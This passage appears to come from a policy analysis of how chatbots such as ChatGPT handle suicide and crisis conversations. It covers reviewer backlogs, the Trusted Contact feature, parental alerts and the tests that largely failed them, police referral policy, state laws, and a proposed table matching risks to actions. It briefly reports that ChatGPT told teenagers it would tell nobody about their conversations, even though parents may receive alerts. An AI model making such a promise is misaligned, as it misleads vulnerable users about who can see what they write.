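Searching conversations for risk can produce more flags than reviewers can read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. The account doesn't establish how long a typical flag waits, but even a small shortage of reviewers can cause long delays. If software flags 1,000 conversations an hour and reviewers can read only 900, in the order they arrive, the backlog grows by 100 every hour and new flags wait longer and longer.

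| Time since the shortage began | Unread conversations | Wait for a new flag |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 900 | 1 hour |
| 1 day | 2,400 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 1 week | 16,800 | 18 hours 40 minutes |

Flags become less useful when review is delayed, even though the classifier's sensitivity stays the same. If a user writes at midnight that they will kill themselves before morning, a reviewer who reads the message at 6 pm the next day can no longer prevent it. A flag about a threat to act next Friday may still be useful two days later. In the threshold formula, delay reduces the benefit of acting, so the reviewer needs a higher probability of danger to justify an intrusive step.

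Reviewers can read the most urgent flags first. If only 50 of the 1,000 conversations an hour are marked "now", those will hardly have to wait. The backlog will then contain less urgent cases and any emergencies the software rated too low, and those could wait for days. The developer should therefore check a random sample of the backlog and publish how long flags wait at each urgency level.

### Trusted Contact, step by step

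*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a woman who died at 29 and had confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend.

OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact in May 2026 to involve someone the user knows in such a crisis. The steps below come from the launch announcement and OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*.

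1. **The user opts in.** An adult with a personal account names one other adult, who has a week to accept.
2. **Software flags a conversation.** It looks for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern.
3. **ChatGPT tells the user.** It warns that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
4. **A person reviews the case.** A small trained team decides whether the concern is serious. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
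5. **The contact gets a short message.** It says that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way and asks the contact to check in. It contains no details or transcripts of the chat.

The design respects the user's choices more than most alternatives do. Users pick the contact in advance, can remove them at any time, and are warned before any message goes out. The warning may prompt some users to call the contact first, but it could lead others to hide their intentions. OpenAI's two pages give no figures on how often either happens.

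Leaving out the chat protects privacy, but the contact can't tell how urgent the matter is. A sister who receives the message during a meeting won't know whether to leave now or call after work. OpenAI could add a time frame, such as "Please try to reach them within the hour," without revealing what the user wrote.

Requiring users to opt in also limits how many people the feature can reach. Suppose 1,000 users are in serious danger and one in 20 has named a contact. Of those 50, the software might flag 45, reviewers might confirm 40, and 25 contacts might see the message within an hour. In this invented example, most of the loss comes from the 950 people who never signed up. ChatGPT could suggest the feature when a user mentions a hard time that isn't yet a crisis.

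OpenAI says that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service, and its messages may take an hour to go out, which is too slow for an overdose. OpenAI has also changed its description of the trigger from self-harm in the announcement to suicide on the help page, so it is unclear whether self-injury without suicidal intent still counts.

### Alerts to parents

OpenAI has a different system for teenagers. Since September 2025, parents who link their account to a teenager's can get alerts in some high-risk situations. OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders in August 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for users aged 13 to 17.

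In October, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media published tests in which the alerts mostly failed. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the group's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. Alerts came only from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history instead of the severity of what a teenager writes.

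Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports another set of tests, in which 450 prompts produced two alerts. Psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource. The failure rate can't be calculated as 249 out of 251, because one alert can cover a whole conversation and a message can warrant a helpline without being serious enough to alert a parent. But ChatGPT sent no further alerts when the sensitive conversations continued.

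OpenAI disputed the findings, saying that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched and that linking accounts can take several hours while it checks the parent's identity. Connecting a teenager to the wrong adult could be dangerous. The company says it has committed to sending alerts within an hour for accounts that are already linked.

Common Sense replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours. This weakens OpenAI's explanation but doesn't rule it out, since "several hours" can mean more than three. In a better test, testers would link the accounts, use them for ordinary homework for a week, and then start the conversations about suicide. If alerts still failed to arrive, OpenAI could not reasonably blame the linking delay or a lack of account history.

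The delay matters even if OpenAI is right. A mother who links the accounts because she is afraid for her son tonight may assume he is safe if she gets no alert. ChatGPT should tell her when the alerts start working. It should also be honest with her son. A director at Common Sense said that ChatGPT tells teenagers it won't tell anybody about their conversations. It can't truthfully promise that if a parent may receive an alert.

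The other routes to help also had gaps. After the August launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals the institute considered warranted. Testers who had registered as adults never got the teenage version, even when they said they were 13. The institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it tests, but says it controls its own findings.

### Does OpenAI call the police about suicide?

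OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. It does refer some threats against other people.

OpenAI's policy of not referring self-harm cases to police probably still holds, but the evidence is indirect. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred such cases in early 2026, but their evidence for OpenAI is the same August 2025 statement. That statement used the word "currently", which left room for the policy to change. In its 2026 account of its safety work, OpenAI says it directs users to seek emergency help in the most serious cases, which leaves users to decide whether to call.

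The policy is sensible for most suicidal users, because unwanted police visits can do harm. It is hardest to defend when someone has taken an overdose, refuses to call and is becoming drowsy. In that situation, crisis counsellors may, as a last resort, send help without consent.

An exception for suicide attempts in progress would be reasonable, with an ambulance or mobile crisis team sent instead of the police where possible. It would require a fast reviewer, a reliable location and a clear warning to users in advance. Even crisis lines have serious difficulty locating people. In American data from 2019 to 2023, emergency services could not find the person in about 14% of dispatches requested by centres that reported figures.

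The policy doesn't cover people who are a danger to themselves and others. If a father writes that he will kill his children and then himself, the threat to the children justifies telling the police.

### What California and New York require

Two American states require operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicide and self-harm. California enacted its law, SB 243, in October 2025.

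| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| Crisis protocol | Prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express either to a crisis service | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and refer users to a crisis service |
| Which chatbots | Those with human-like responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Those designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship |
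| Enforcement | Injured users can sue | The attorney general can seek penalties |

California also requires operators to publish their protocol and, from July 2027, to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Neither state requires a human reviewer, a message to relatives or a check on whether the user reached help. The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety, because an operator could raise it by showing a helpline banner to people who don't need one.

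Neither law clearly settles whether it covers general-purpose assistants. California's definition depends partly on what a chatbot can do, and an assistant that remembers a user and chats about their loneliness may well fit. The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but people use assistants for much more. New York's definition depends more on design. It covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a personal dialogue. New York also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so an assistant's developer has a better argument there than in California that the law doesn't apply.

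A developer would be wise to follow both laws anyway, since the required referral is easy to add. But a developer that built only what they require would have no protocol for chest pain, poisoning, psychosis or threats to others.

### When the usual route is wrong

**Minors.** A parent is usually the best person to tell about a child in danger, but some children are in danger from a parent. The 15-year-old who wrote "dont tell my mum" may fear an argument or violence. The assistant should ask what they are afraid would happen, and should not promise secrecy. It can help them plan what to say if home is safe, and should suggest a teacher, another adult or a child protection service if it isn't. The assistant can't assume that an adult will hear about the danger, because teenagers whose parents haven't linked an account get no parental notifications (Youth AI Safety Institute, *ChatGPT for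 Teens*).

**Unknown location.** In an emergency, the assistant should first say "call your local emergency number now" and then ask for the country, because "call 911" is useless advice in many places. When a reporter for The Verge tested several chatbots, Character.AI, Claude and DeepSeek all pointed to American crisis lines, though some also gave international numbers or asked where the reporter was. The user's internet address may suggest a country, but it can be wrong and isn't precise enough to send an ambulance to the right flat.

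**Countries without a helpline.** OpenAI's 2025 policy directed Americans to 988, people in Britain to Samaritans, and everyone else to an international directory. If the directory lists nothing in the user's country or language, the assistant can suggest a hospital, a local doctor or someone who can stay with the user. This gap in coverage is large, because 73% of people who die by suicide live in low- and middle-income countries, according to World Health Organization figures that Saltz and Leibowicz cite. DistressBench assumes American crisis services, so its results can't show how well assistants handle referrals elsewhere.

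If a woman has just described her husband's violence, a message to him could endanger her. Before suggesting a call, the assistant should ask whether she can talk safely and whether anyone else reads her phone. It should never contact the person she fears, even if she named him earlier as her trusted contact. The warning before a Trusted Contact message would be a natural place to ask whether that person is still safe to tell. The same question matters in psychosis, because the user may have delusions about a relative. The assistant can't tell whether the user's fear of that relative is justified, so another contact is safer.

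### Matching risks to actions

The routing proposed below combines the clinical tools with the evidence on each action, and nobody has tested it as a whole. For routine cases in every domain, the assistant gives ordinary advice. If the assistant lacks the fact that would decide the urgency level, it asks for that fact and gives the emergency advice in the same reply. If a user writes "I took my pills and now I just want to sleep", the assistant should therefore explain when to call an ambulance without waiting for the user to answer any questions.

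"Who else may be told" means people the developer may contact or allow to read the chat, assuming users knew when they signed up that this could happen.

| Domain | Now | Within 24 to 48 hours | Within a week | Who else may be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Emergency number; someone to stay with the user | Crisis line today, then a clinician | Doctor or therapist; helpline number to keep | A reviewer; a chosen contact; a minor's parent if home is safe; an ambulance for an attempt in progress |
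| Violence by the user | Move away from the target; emergency number | Crisis line or mental health team; same-day human review | Doctor or therapist | A reviewer; police if the threat to life is credible |
| Violence against the user | Emergency number, if it is safe to call | Domestic abuse or child protection service | The same service, or legal advice | Nobody without the user's agreement, except to protect a child or save a life |
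| Intoxication, withdrawal or poisoning | Ambulance | Poison centre at once for a possible exposure; doctor the same day for risky withdrawal | Doctor or addiction service | As for self-harm if the overdose was deliberate; otherwise nobody |
| Psychosis or mania | Emergency number; a safe adult to look after any children | Crisis team or doctor, with someone the user trusts | Doctor or the user's mental health team | A reviewer; a chosen contact who is not part of the delusion |
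| Physical illness | Ambulance | Doctor or urgent care clinic | Doctor's appointment | Nobody, unless the user asks |
| No domain fits | Emergency number if the person can't eat, drink or stay safe | Doctor or crisis line | Doctor or therapist | Nobody, unless the user asks |
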